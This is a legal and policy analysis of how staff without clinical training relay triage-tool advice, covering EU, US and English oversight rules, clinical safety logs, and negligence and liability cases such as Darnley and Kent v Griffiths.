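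UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. If they are true, a written right to override would have done little for these staff unless it also protected them from the target, as the federal bill's ban on adverse reviews might.

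### Should untrained staff have the right?

There is a reasonable case for leaving call handlers out of these laws, because their judgment may be worse than the tool's. Health advisors tend to think NHS Pathways is too cautious, so many would probably rate callers as less urgent if they could override it. Even clinicians find it hard to judge who can wait. In Sexton and colleagues' study, they rated more of the sickest patients as able to wait than health advisors did. That comparison does not isolate the effect of judgment, but it gives no reason to expect that people with ten weeks of training would downgrade callers safely.

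Overrides would also make advice uneven. Two callers with the same symptoms would hear different things depending on who answered, and the large differences between individual clinicians in that study suggest how far apart the answers could be. A uniform tool can repeat the same mistake across callers, as NHS Pathways did, in the coroner's view, when it ranked anaphylaxis too low. But when the maker changed that ranking, the change applied to every caller, whereas a worker who overrides a bad rule corrects the advice for only one.

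The weakness of this argument is that some staff already depart from the tool without saying so, by repeating a question or restarting the triage until they get the disposition they want. If overrides were recorded, the maker could at least see which recommendations staff distrust. The federal bill would require employers to look for such patterns, though only in feedback from health care professionals. But if the maker trained the model on staff corrections, as OneAdvanced says it can do with those of GPs, the tool could start to repeat the mistakes of untrained staff.

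Escalation avoids most of these problems because the worker can object without knowing the right answer. The advisor who doubted the optician recommendation could pass the call to a paramedic without working out what was wrong with the patient's eye. The paramedic then made the decision, so the caller did not have to rely on the advisor's untrained opinion. Escalation also leaves a record, so the service can count how often staff question a particular disposition.

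Escalation works only if the employer accepts that many escalations will be unnecessary. An advisor whose manager criticises her for wasting a nurse's time will soon stop asking. A right to escalate without penalty would therefore be more useful to most call handlers than a right to override the recommendation. Section 202 of the federal bill comes close to providing that right to escalate.

Escalating to a clinician can adequately replace the power to upgrade a call only if the clinician responds in time. Oliver Shelley's call handler would have done more for him if she could have sent an ambulance on her own suspicion instead of joining a queue. Services could set a time limit after which an unanswered escalation automatically moves the caller to a more urgent response. Cumbria Health already hands back less urgent ambulance cases that it fails to check within 30 or 60 minutes, but a caller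 whose health advisor suspects meningitis would need a much shorter limit.

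## What must an organisation do before it gives staff such a tool?

A call handler can question a doubtful recommendation only if her employer has given her access to a clinician, taught her when to consult one and made clear that she may. The employer makes most of these arrangements before her first shift. European Union law requires them of organisations that use high-risk AI. The main American federal rule prohibits discrimination through the tool, and English standards require a written argument that the tool is safe.

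### The European Union: emergency calls as high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes, shows that the high-risk list in Annex III still includes systems that classify emergency calls, decide the order in which emergency services go out, or triage emergency patients.

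The EU AI Act covers only software that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. California's AB 1979 uses almost the same words, so fixed-rule tools probably fall outside both laws. This is slightly less certain for the EU, because the Act's rules on data also cover high-risk AI systems that involve no training. NHS 111 is outside the Act in any case, because it is an English service advising people in England.

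The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of which software is high-risk. Software that listens to an emergency call, compares it with past calls and helps the call-taker judge its severity is high-risk, even though a person makes the decision. This closely describes the cardiac arrest model in Copenhagen. Software that only transcribes a poor line and picks out keywords, or that books medical appointments, is not high-risk under this heading. An urgent advice line is a harder case, because the draft describes emergency calls as people contacting an emergency service for help. A tool on such a line would probably be high-risk if it helped decide who gets an ambulance.

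The July amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Triage software that is a medical device and needs an outside body's approval before sale instead comes under the Act's product rules, which start on 2 August 2028. The later date will probably apply to many AI triage tools, because EU device law generally requires such approval for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

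The Act applies to tools already on the market by the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private call centre that buys an established triage model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties.

Once the duties apply, the organisation must follow the maker's instructions and make sure any input data it controls is relevant to the tool's purpose. In a call centre, that data includes the answers staff enter, so poor training in asking follow-up questions could arguably put the organisation in breach. The organisation must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool may endanger people even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the maker and the authorities and stop using the tool, so it needs another way to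 handle calls the same day.

Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. The assessment must cover how human oversight will work and how people can complain. The organisation must tell callers that it is using such a system, and in practice the call handler may have to tell them.

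An organisation can also take on the maker's duties by accident. If a clinic has its receptionists use a general-purpose chatbot to triage emergencies, Article 25 makes the clinic the provider, the Act's term for the maker. The clinic then has to test and document the system. The chatbot's developer must help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

### Could a call handler be the overseer?

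Under Article 14, the maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Under Article 26, the deploying organisation must assign this oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. The Act does not require a professional qualification, but it lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table compares that list with the training and powers of an NHS 111 health advisor, as if the advisor's tool were AI.

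| The overseer must be able to | Could a health advisor do it? |
|---|---|
| Understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly | Partly. She can learn its known limits, but may not recognise a plausible rating as wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Yes, though awareness may not prevent it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Yes, if it is a plain disposition |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | No. She can only bring in a clinician |
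| Interrupt the system or stop it safely | On her own call, by ending the questions |

On this comparison she could not be the sole overseer, mainly because she lacks the authority. Her employer could give her that authority by adding a line to her job description, but she would not be competent to use it. A short course on AI would probably not make her competent, since planted errors misled even the trained doctors in Pakistan.

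The Act does not require the overseer to be the person on the phone, or to check every output. An organisation could appoint clinicians as overseers and have call handlers alert them to anything that seems wrong. That would probably comply, but only if the clinicians see enough calls. Most NHS 111 calls never reach a clinical advisor, and clinicians who see only a few cases cannot easily tell that the tool is failing on the others. They would also need regular samples of calls that nobody escalated.

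The Act separately treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, so a call centre that uses AI to mark its handlers' calls has a second system to manage.

For medical devices, the July amendment lets the Commission limit Article 14's requirements where device law already gives at least equal protection. That power does not cover Article 26, so the organisation would still have to choose someone competent to oversee the tool.

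Since February 2025, Article 4 has required organisations using any AI system, whatever its risk, to take measures on their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. The original text required measures to ensure "a sufficient level" as far as the organisation could. The July version requires only measures to support the development of literacy, and adds that nobody has to guarantee a particular level in any individual. The change is a little smaller than *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, suggests when it describes a move from a duty of result to one of effort, since the old wording already required only best efforts. Even so, a call centre could now meet Article 4 with a training session that several handlers did not understand, though it could not appoint those handlers as overseers, because Article 26 still requires competence.

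### The United States: discrimination

The federal rule covers older and simpler tools than the AI Act does. Section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, applies to health programmes that receive federal money. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools. They must also make continuing reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

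The rule covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. An American clinic that gave its staff a fixed-rule tool like NHS Pathways would therefore have to comply.

Section 92.210 appears to remain in force after a recent court ruling. The International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities Final Rule* (2026) reported in June that a federal court had struck out provisions extending sex discrimination to gender identity. An August 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Part 92* still lists section 92.210 in its contents.

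These duties fall on the organisation. The worker who relays the output has no defined part in them, though she may be the first to see a problem. If a tool matches its questions to the caller's age and sex, the organisation should find this by checking the inputs. Using these two protected characteristics is not unlawful in itself, because they often matter medically. The same check would miss the problem with a tool that relies on callers describing their own pain, because disability is not one of its inputs. Such a tool could fail a patient like Hannah Royle, who did not speak, and the general ban on discrimination would still apply to it. To find such problems, the organisation would have to ask its call handlers which callers the questions do not work for.

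SB 503, California's law on bias in clinical AI, uses AB 1979's definition of a clinical decision support system, so it probably does not cover a fixed-rule flowchart. It will also rarely apply to a clerk who relays AI advice directly, because AB 1979 forbids this in clinics and hospitals. It matters more when a nurse uses an AI rating to make a decision and a clerk passes on that decision.

### England: the safety case and the hazard log

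Two national standards govern health software in England, whether it follows fixed rules or learns from data. DCB0129 applies to makers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both are mandatory, according to NHS Digital's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements*. The maker assesses and documents its product's risks and gives the findings to the health organisation, as NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains. The organisation must then manage the risks of using the product in its own service.

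The tool's manufacturer and the organisation deploying it each keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm a patient and what prevents each one. Each also writes a clinical safety case report, which sets out the evidence that the system is safe for a given use in a given place. The *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022) of ELFT, an NHS trust in east London, requires the clinical safety officer responsible for this work to be an experienced clinician with a current registration. A health advisor could not hold the post, though many of the hazards in the log would involve her work.

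The organisation must do more than file the maker's log. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 clinical safety case report* offers customers a template that includes a local log for recording local factors, local controls and the remaining risk. Staffing is one local factor. The maker of a tool designed for GPs might list "the clinician reviews the result" as a control, but that control disappears when a practice gives the tool to its receptionists.

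National approval does not remove an organisation's duty to manage clinical risk. NHS Digital's safety group endorsed the safety work behind a technical guide for decision-support software in urgent care, but NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* says that the maker and the deploying organisation are still responsible for managing that risk. For NHS Pathways, the licence conditions on training and clinical cover supply some of the controls, but each service still has to show that they work in its own setting, including on night shifts.

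The standards are under review. According to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, the consultation on them was due to close on 11 September 2026.

The organisation also needs to know whether the tool is a medical device. In Britain, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat illness. Triage software that uses symptoms to work out how soon someone needs care usually qualifies, but software that only books appointments or stores notes usually does not. Whether the software learns does not affect this, which is why NHS Pathways and Visiba Triage are both devices. Makers of Class 1 devices such as NHS Pathways generally declare for themselves that their devices comply, while a Class IIa device such as Visiba Triage needs an independent body's approval.

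Neither class shows that the tool is safe with untrained staff. The buyer has to check whether the maker's stated purpose includes use by non-clinicians. If it doesn't, the maker's evidence may not apply to them.

### A stroke that the tool rates as routine

The invented entry below shows how a call centre might log one failure. A man is having a stroke, and his wife rings to say he has had "a funny turn". The call handler enters "dizziness", and an AI tool trained on past calls recommends a GP appointment within three days.

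| Part of the entry | What the log records | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The training data included few strokes that began with dizziness, and the caller's words were vague | Maker's clinical safety officer |
| Effect | The patient misses treatment that works only in the first hours, and dies or is left disabled | |
| Control 1 | Fixed questions about the face, arms and speech come before the AI rating, and any "yes" sends an ambulance | Maker's clinical safety officer |
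| Control 2 | The handler passes the call to a clinician if something sounds wrong | Call centre manager |
| Control 3 | The handler tells the caller which changes mean ringing 999 | Call centre manager |
| Control 4 | A clinician reviews every routine rating for a problem that began suddenly, within 15 minutes | Clinical lead |
| Control 5 | Staff compare routine ratings with hospital stroke admissions each month | Call centre's clinical safety officer |
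| Remaining risk | Two missed strokes a year if handlers notice half of those that reach them, four if they notice none | Call centre's clinical safety officer |

Controls 2 and 3 depend entirely on the call handler. If she doesn't notice a problem, or forgets the warning at the end of a long shift, no software or colleague will catch the omission during the call. Making the manager responsible requires the manager to train and supervise handlers, but it does not make these controls more reliable.

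Control 1 depends on the handler as well as the software. She has to ask the questions as written and decide whether "he's not making much sense" counts as a yes to the question about speech. Control 4 depends on her less, because a clinician looks at the case even if she is content with it, but only if she has recorded that the problem began suddenly. Control 5 does nothing for this patient, but the service would learn from it within weeks that the tool was missing strokes, which a handler is unlikely to learn from her own calls.

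The figures for remaining risk come from simple, invented assumptions. Suppose that each year ten callers with strokes get past the fixed questions and the tool rates them as routine. If handlers notice half, five remain, and if the clinician's review catches three in five of those, two strokes go unnoticed. If handlers notice none, all ten go to the review, which misses four. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out any benefit from control 3.

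So the entry's estimate of harm can double depending on how often a non-clinical worker notices a plausible error. Nobody has measured that well for NHS 111, let alone for an AI tool. A careful safety officer would log four until she had tested the handlers with simulated calls. She might also have clinicians review more calls, which would cost money but would not depend on the handler having doubts.

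The log should list controls that auditors can check, such as a clinician reviewing a call within 15 minutes. "Staff will use their judgement" is not an adequate control, because auditors will struggle to check whether a handler should have felt uneasy.

### Records that show who erred

When the family in this example complains, an investigator needs to compare what the caller said, what the handler entered, what the tool recommended and what the handler then told the caller, because each mismatch points to a different party.

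| What the records show | Where the error probably lies |
|---|---|
| The caller describes slurred speech and the handler enters "no" | The handler, or her training in probing |
| The handler enters "yes" and the tool still rates the call as routine | The maker, or whoever changed the local settings |
| The tool recommends an ambulance and the handler advises a GP | The handler |
| The handler asks for a clinician at 14:05 and none answers until 15:40 | The deploying organisation |
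| The handler enters every answer correctly, and no question covers the symptom | The maker |

The first and third of these need a recording of the call. The software's log contains the answer "no" but not the words that led to it. It also would not show that a handler had steered the triage towards the result she wanted, as some did at the sites Turnbull and colleagues observed. A recording can also clear the worker by showing that she asked the question properly and that the caller answered no.

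The investigator also needs to know which version of the tool was used, because today's release of NHS Pathways may not give the same disposition as the one in use on the day. With a fixed-rule tool, anyone with the right release and the recorded answers can rerun the call and get the same result. A trained model may be harder to rerun, especially if it has continued learning since the call or gives varying answers to the same input. The organisation should therefore store the recommendation, the model version and its settings.

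The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. Their logs must identify the people who checked the result. The Act sets no such minimum for emergency triage, so a buyer who wants the log to include the answers, the version and the handler's identity should ask for this before signing the contract.

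The organisation must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for this work. Oliver Shelley died in July 2024, and the coroner's report about his calls came out in 2026. Makers must keep their technical documents for ten years after a system goes on the market, so after a long delay an investigator could learn how the tool was built but have no record of what the handler typed into it.

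## Who must compensate a patient harmed by relayed advice?

In England, the organisation that answered the call usually pays any compensation. A patient could sue the call handler, but the handler is unlikely to have the money, and the employer is normally liable for the handler's carelessness. It is less clear who pays when the handler did the job properly and the advice was still wrong.

The usual claim is for negligence, which requires the patient to prove four things: the defendant owed him a duty to take reasonable care, it fell below the standard the law expects, this failure caused him harm, and the harm led to a loss that a court can value in money, such as lost earnings or the cost of care. A patient who follows careless advice to wait, but recovers as well as he would have otherwise, has no loss and so no claim.

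The two most useful English cases concern non-clinical staff who gave patients wrong information. Neither involved a decision-support tool of any kind.

### Michael Darnley and the receptionist

On 17 May 2010 an unknown attacker hit Michael Darnley, aged 26, on the back of the head in south London. His friend Robert Tubman drove him to the A&E department at Mayday Hospital in Croydon, where they arrived at 20:26. This account comes from the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018).

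Darnley told the receptionist that he thought he had a head injury and felt very unwell. He and the man with him said he needed urgent attention. She told him to sit down and said he would have to wait up to four or five hours. When he said he felt about to collapse, she answered that if he did, he would be treated as an emergency.

The waiting time was wrong, because under the hospital's normal procedure a triage nurse saw anyone with a head injury, usually within 30 minutes. Darnley left after 19 minutes because he felt too ill to stay and wanted to take paracetamol at home. He told nobody, but the receptionists noticed he had gone and asked the next shift to look out for him.

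At about 21:30 he was in bed at his mother's house and banged on the wall to alert his sister. An ambulance brought him back to the hospital at 22:38, and a scan showed a large bleed pressing on his brain. Surgeons at another hospital began operating at 01:00. He has permanent brain damage, with severe paralysis of his left side.

The trial judge found that if the receptionist had told Darnley a nurse would see him within 30 minutes, he would have stayed, collapsed in the hospital, had surgery sooner and made a very nearly full recovery. The judge also found that the trust could have foreseen that someone who expected to wait four or five hours might leave. But he dismissed the claim because, in his view, receptionists had no duty to protect patients from the consequences of leaving, and leaving was Darnley's own decision.

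In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2017), the Court of Appeal rejected the claim by two to one. Lord Justice Jackson thought a duty not to give inaccurate waiting times would add a new layer of responsibility for clerical staff, and he feared endless litigation about who said what in waiting rooms. Lord Justice Sales regarded waiting times as a courtesy that hospitals might stop offering if they could be sued over them. Lord Justice McCombe dissented because he thought a hospital had a duty not to misinform its patients, whichever member of staff was speaking.

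The UK Supreme Court unanimously sided with McCombe. Lord Lloyd-Jones explained that the case needed no new duty, since hospitals with casualty departments have long owed a duty of care to people who come to them ill or injured. Once the receptionist booked Darnley in, he was a patient, and the trust had to take reasonable care not to give him misleading information that could foreseeably cause him physical injury. The trust itself owes this duty, so it applies whether or not the speaker is medically qualified.

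Whether there was a breach depends partly on the speaker's job. The court compared the receptionist with "an averagely competent and well-informed person performing the function of a receptionist" in an emergency department. A receptionist does not have to give medical advice or predict waiting times to the minute, but she should know the department's usual procedure for head injuries, as both receptionists on duty did. Telling Darnley only about the four- or five-hour wait was therefore negligent.

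His decision to leave did not defeat the claim, because the trust could have foreseen it and the wrong information was part of his reason for leaving. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the High Court to assess his damages.

Lord Lloyd-Jones thought the fears about litigation were exaggerated, since a patient still has to prove what the receptionist said. Neither receptionist could remember the conversation, so the trial judge relied on Tubman's evidence. A caller to NHS 111 may have stronger proof, because a recording of the call can show what the health advisor said.

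### A late ambulance and a false reassurance

In the Court of Appeal case *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors* (2000), the claimant had an asthma attack at home on 16 February 1991. Her doctor rang the London Ambulance Service at 16:25 and asked for an ambulance immediately. Her husband rang at 16:38, and the service told him to allow another seven or eight minutes. When the doctor rang again at 16:54, the service said the ambulance should be a couple of minutes. It arrived at 17:05, and she stopped breathing.

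The trial judge found that the ambulance had taken 34 minutes to travel 6.5 miles and that a crew member had falsified the arrival time. The ambulance could have arrived at least 14 minutes sooner, which would very probably have prevented the arrest. He awarded the patient £362,377.

The ambulance service argued on appeal that it had no duty to arrive within a reasonable time. The argument had some support, since the legal scholar Kevin Williams notes that a series of cases in the 1990s had held that the other emergency services had no duty to go to the aid of people in danger. Lord Woolf rejected it because the ambulance service provides health care, and this ambulance was for one named patient. By accepting the call, the service took on a duty of care to her. False reassurance also deprived her of another way to get to hospital, since her doctor would probably have asked her husband to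 drive her if the doctor had known how long the ambulance would take.

Lord Woolf set a limit that matters for telephone triage. In the case before him, an ambulance had been available and nobody else needed it. He said the courts might not be the right place to decide a complaint that a service had too few ambulances or crews.

On NHS 111, the equivalent would be a complaint that a service had too few clinicians to ring patients back. A complaint that a call handler gave a misleading callback time should be easier to bring. Oliver Shelley's parents waited far longer than the 20 minutes they were told to expect. If the service knew its queue was that long, it could easily have given an honest figure, and the family might have gone to hospital sooner. A claim over his death would still have to prove causation, and the inquest jury did not find that the delay caused it.

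### When the worker relays wrong advice correctly

In the invented stroke call described earlier, the handler enters "dizziness", an AI tool recommends a GP appointment within three days, and she tells the caller this. The organisation almost certainly owes the patient a duty of care because it accepted the call. Telling a stroke patient to wait three days is also misleading information that could foreseeably injure him.

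Whether anyone breached that duty is less clear, and there is little direct authority on it. NHS Resolution (2026), which handles negligence claims against the NHS, says in its AI guidance that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment that uses AI tools. Barristers at 4 Pump Court, in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), say that few AI liability cases have reached the courts. The answers below therefore apply older rules to a new situation.

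Under the *Darnley* standard, a court would compare the health advisor with an averagely competent and well-informed person in the same post. A&E receptionists don't have to give medical advice, but relaying it is most of a health advisor's job, so the standard has to include doing that well. If she handled the questions and answers as her training required, she has probably not been negligent. Health advisors aren't allowed to substitute their own advice, so the average one would have given the same advice.

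The call handler could still be negligent if something in the call should have made her fetch a clinician. The ambulance service accepted that Hannah Royle's first call should have gone to a clinician. Accurately relaying a 12-hour callback would be a weak defence to that failure.

A court would expect more of a nurse who passed on the same rating. Under the *Bolam* test used by English courts, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have done the same and their view withstands logical analysis. NHS Resolution advises clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. Medical Protection, which supports health professionals facing claims, has warned that clinicians who follow bad AI advice could become the "liability sink" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*).

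The less a call handler knows about medicine, the harder it is for a patient to prove that the handler was careless. An organisation could therefore remove one source of successful claims by taking nurses off the phones. But patients can also argue that the organisation itself was negligent, and the law would be perverse if they could not.

In *Darnley*, nobody suggested that the trust was wrong to put staff without medical training at its front desk. A future claimant could argue that, for example if a practice gave its receptionists an AI tool designed for GPs. The claimant could also attack the training, the supply of clinicians or the decision to buy the tool. Lawyers at Clyde & Co, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), single out failures to investigate a tool properly, or to make sure its users understand it, as important factors in whether someone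 was negligent.

These arguments are harder to make against an NHS 111 provider, because every other provider uses NHS Pathways too and none of them can rewrite it. But a provider that learned of a weakness and did nothing would be at greater risk of liability. In the case of Muluembet Yohanes, London Ambulance Service could at least say that it had asked the maker to change the supporting information.

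### Vicarious liability and the non-delegable duty

In ordinary cases the employer must compensate the patient, because vicarious liability makes employers pay for their staff's negligence. If the handler mishears "slurred speech" and enters "no", the patient can claim from the handler's employer without showing that anyone else did anything wrong.

Vicarious liability does not help a patient when the handler was careful, because no employee has done anything wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* reasons that nobody can be vicariously liable for AI because it has no legal personality, so the employer cannot be vicariously liable for the software either. The statement, published in July 2026 by a group of senior lawyers and academics, does not bind the courts, though they are likely to consider it.

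The patient may have a stronger claim under a non-delegable duty, a duty that an organisation still owes after giving the work to someone else. Hospitals owe one to the patients they treat. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it in patient care. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. It would have to compensate the patient and could then, as Mills & Reeve explains, seek a contribution from the developer.

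Lawyers differ on how far this goes. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reads the statement to mean that the organisation is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Clyde & Co also thinks a trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool, but it expects defendants to argue that a clinician who reasonably relied on a wrong output did not breach their duty, and that the claim therefore fails.

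The two views are compatible if a careless developer built the tool, because the trust can then be liable for the developer's failure even though its own clinician did nothing wrong. They conflict when nobody was careless. Suppose the developer tested its model properly, the trust checked it and trained its staff, and the model still missed an unusual stroke. On the broad reading of the trust's non-delegable duty, the trust must compensate the patient. On the narrower reading, the duty makes the trust liable only for a lack of care by those it relies on, so the patient gets nothing. The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, because the broad one would make a hospital liable for an error by a carefully built model but not for the same error by a careful doctor.

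A court would also have to decide whether a company that runs an NHS 111 line owes a non-delegable duty to a caller it never sees. *Darnley* and *Kent* show that a health service's relationship with a patient can begin at a reception desk or on the phone, but both concern the ordinary duty of care.

The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", which may exclude fixed-rule tools. That probably makes little difference, because a non-delegable duty does not depend on the technology. Carelessness may even be easier to prove with fixed rules. A patient harmed by NHS Pathways' old ranking of anaphylaxis could have asked why its clinicians chose Category 2, but would have had to show that no responsible body of experts would have done so.

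The table applies these rules to different failures.

| What went wrong | Was the handler negligent? | The patient's best argument against the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| The caller describes slurred speech and the handler enters "no" | Probably | Vicarious liability |
| The handler relays the advice accurately but ignores a rule that required her to fetch a clinician | Probably | Vicarious liability |
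| The handler gives a callback time that her employer knows is out of date | Probably not | The organisation's own negligence |
| The organisation gives receptionists a tool meant for GPs | Probably not | The organisation's own negligence |
| The maker tested the tool carelessly and everyone else took care | No | Non-delegable duty, if the organisation owes one |
| Everyone took care and the tool missed an unusual case | No | Probably none |

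### NHS Resolution and the bill

Under the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, the NHS organisation remains the legal defendant, but NHS Resolution runs the case and pays the costs. A patient who wins therefore does not depend on the organisation having the money. Members with fewer and cheaper claims pay lower contributions, so they still have a financial reason to avoid mistakes.

Private companies that treat NHS patients can join NHS Resolution's scheme. The NHS 111 provider Practice Plus Group was a member from April 2025 to March 2026, according to NHS Resolution's *Confirmation of Scheme Cover* (2025). Its cover was unlimited but applied only to clinical negligence. A wrong disposition from a health advisor would probably count, even though she isn't a clinician, because she is triaging an NHS patient.

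NHS Resolution confirmed in September 2026 that its schemes cover care that involves AI, in guidance accompanying a report by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Cover continues even if staff use AI in a way their employer has not approved, as long as they are diagnosing, treating or caring for NHS patients in the course of their employment. If a receptionist broke the rules by typing a caller's symptoms into a chatbot, the schemes might therefore still cover the patient's claim, provided that the receptionist's work counts as care.

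NHS Resolution also expects patients to sue the NHS organisation that treated them far more often than the company that made the AI, though the organisation could still try to recover the money from that company. If a patient dies and a member of staff who wilfully departed from the proper process faces criminal charges of gross negligence, NHS Resolution will not fund the defence.

The guidance is less useful for call handlers than for doctors because its advice on liability is about clinicians, although it lists triage with note-taking and chatbots as an example of an administrative or operational tool. According to the guidance, one question in a claim is likely to be whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply their own judgment. In a claim about a health advisor's call, a lawyer would do better to ask whether the advisor followed her training and whether her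 employer had given her a clinician to call.

### How the odds decide a claim

Breach is often easier to prove than causation. Suppose the service used by the man with the stroke had promised that a clinician would review every case rated routine if the problem had begun suddenly, but nobody reviewed his. The service admits that this was negligent, and both sides agree that his disability has cost him £2 million.

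He first has to show that a clinician would have sent an ambulance. He probably can, although Sexton and colleagues' study found that clinicians miss some emergencies too.

Then he has to show that prompt treatment would have prevented the disability. Suppose that treatment could no longer work by the time he reached hospital, and that prompt treatment prevents disability in 60% of patients like him. The delay then more likely than not caused his disability, so he receives the whole £2 million, with no deduction for the 40% chance that he would have been disabled anyway.

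If prompt treatment works for only 40% of such patients, he would probably have been disabled even if the clinician had reviewed his case. He receives nothing, although the service made the same mistake and deprived him of a substantial chance of recovery. English courts do not award a proportion of the damages for a lost chance of a better medical outcome, though some American states allow such claims.

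The table shows the effect on 100 patients with identical claims.

| | Prompt treatment works for 60% | Prompt treatment works for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom the delay disabled | 60 | 40 |
| Patients who win | 100 | 0 |
| Total compensation under the English rule | £200 million | £0 |
| Total if each patient received a share matching the lost chance | £120 million | £80 million |

In the first group, 40 patients receive £2 million each for a disability that the delay did not cause, while 40 patients in the second group receive nothing for a disability that it did cause. The rule is crude, but nobody can tell which patients these are, and a court has to decide one claim at a time.

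The answer also depends on how well late treatment works. Suppose prompt treatment prevents disability in 60 patients out of 100 and late treatment still prevents it in 30. Prompt treatment would have prevented disability in 30 of the 70 patients disabled after late treatment, or about 43%. The service could argue that the patient's claim should fail because that is less than half, even though prompt treatment works more often than not. Both sides would also bring evidence about the patient, such as his age and the type of stroke, so that the court did not have to rely on averages.

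In *Darnley* the trial judge found that earlier surgery would have led to a very nearly full recovery, so the appeals could concentrate on duty and on the patient's decision to leave. The coroner in Thomas Mallinson's case concluded that he would most likely have survived if he had reached hospital in time. A claimant needs this kind of finding too, though a civil court would decide the point for itself.

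AI can make it harder to prove what would have happened without a mistake. If a handler left out a symptom, the patient has to show that the tool would have recommended something different with the symptom included. An expert can rerun a fixed-rule tool to find out, but Clyde & Co warns that it may be hard to recreate what proper use of an AI tool would have produced. The Law Gazette reports that the taskforce expects possible "liability gaps" where causation is hard to prove.

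When several careless people contribute to one injury, and no single contribution was necessary or enough to cause it, a court may accept that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. The patient then doesn't have to prove that he would have been unharmed without that defendant's mistake. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. It would not help the patient in the 40% example, because the stroke would probably have disabled him anyway.

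The patient's own conduct can reduce the award, as Mishcon de Reya notes. For example, a patient could lose part of his compensation if the handler clearly told him to ring 999 should his chest pain get worse, and he waited until morning even though it had.

### The United States

The basic rule in American law is similar, although each state has its own rules. Employers are generally liable for staff negligence in the course of their work, so a clinic would usually be liable if a clerk misreported a nurse's instructions. The clinic or its insurer would normally pay, because the US has no national equivalent of NHS Resolution's scheme.

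Licensing law may give some patients an extra argument. In many states, a patient can use an employer's breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. From January 2027, a California clinic that has AI instruct a clerk in work reserved for licensed staff will violate AB 1979, even if the clerk relays the advice perfectly. The patient could then point to the clinic's decision to use the tool that way, so the clerk's lack of fault would matter less. The patient would still have to prove that the advice caused the injury.

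Public emergency call centres are harder to sue in the United States. Many states give 911 centres, and often their dispatchers, immunity from claims for ordinary negligence, though commonly not for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Some courts also hold that a 911 service owes its duty to the public as a whole, unless it made a specific promise to a caller who then relied on it. A patient in the position of the claimant in *Kent* might succeed because of such a promise, since her family waited for an ambulance that the service kept saying was nearly there. A caller harmed because a dispatcher carelessly chose the wrong answer in a fixed-rule script could have a good claim in England but none in many American states. Private advice lines and clinics generally cannot rely on these immunities.

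## Can the cost be passed to the company that made the tool?

Suppose the call centre in the invented stroke case pays the man £2 million, then learns that the maker tested its model on hardly any strokes that began with dizziness. A claim to recover some or all of the money from the maker would rest mainly on the contract between them. The man could also have sued the maker directly, either under product liability law, which does not require proof of carelessness, or in negligence, which does. Against either of his claims, the maker could argue that its tool only gave advice and that a person decided what to tell him.

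### Is software a product?

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, even if nobody was careless. Parliament passed it with physical goods in mind. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, explains that the Act covers AI built into something tangible, such as a robot, but that pure software is unlikely to count as goods. Phillips treats the exclusion of software as settled.

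A patient harmed by a faulty thermometer can therefore use the Act, but a patient harmed by NHS Pathways or a trained triage model probably can't, even though regulators class all three as medical devices.

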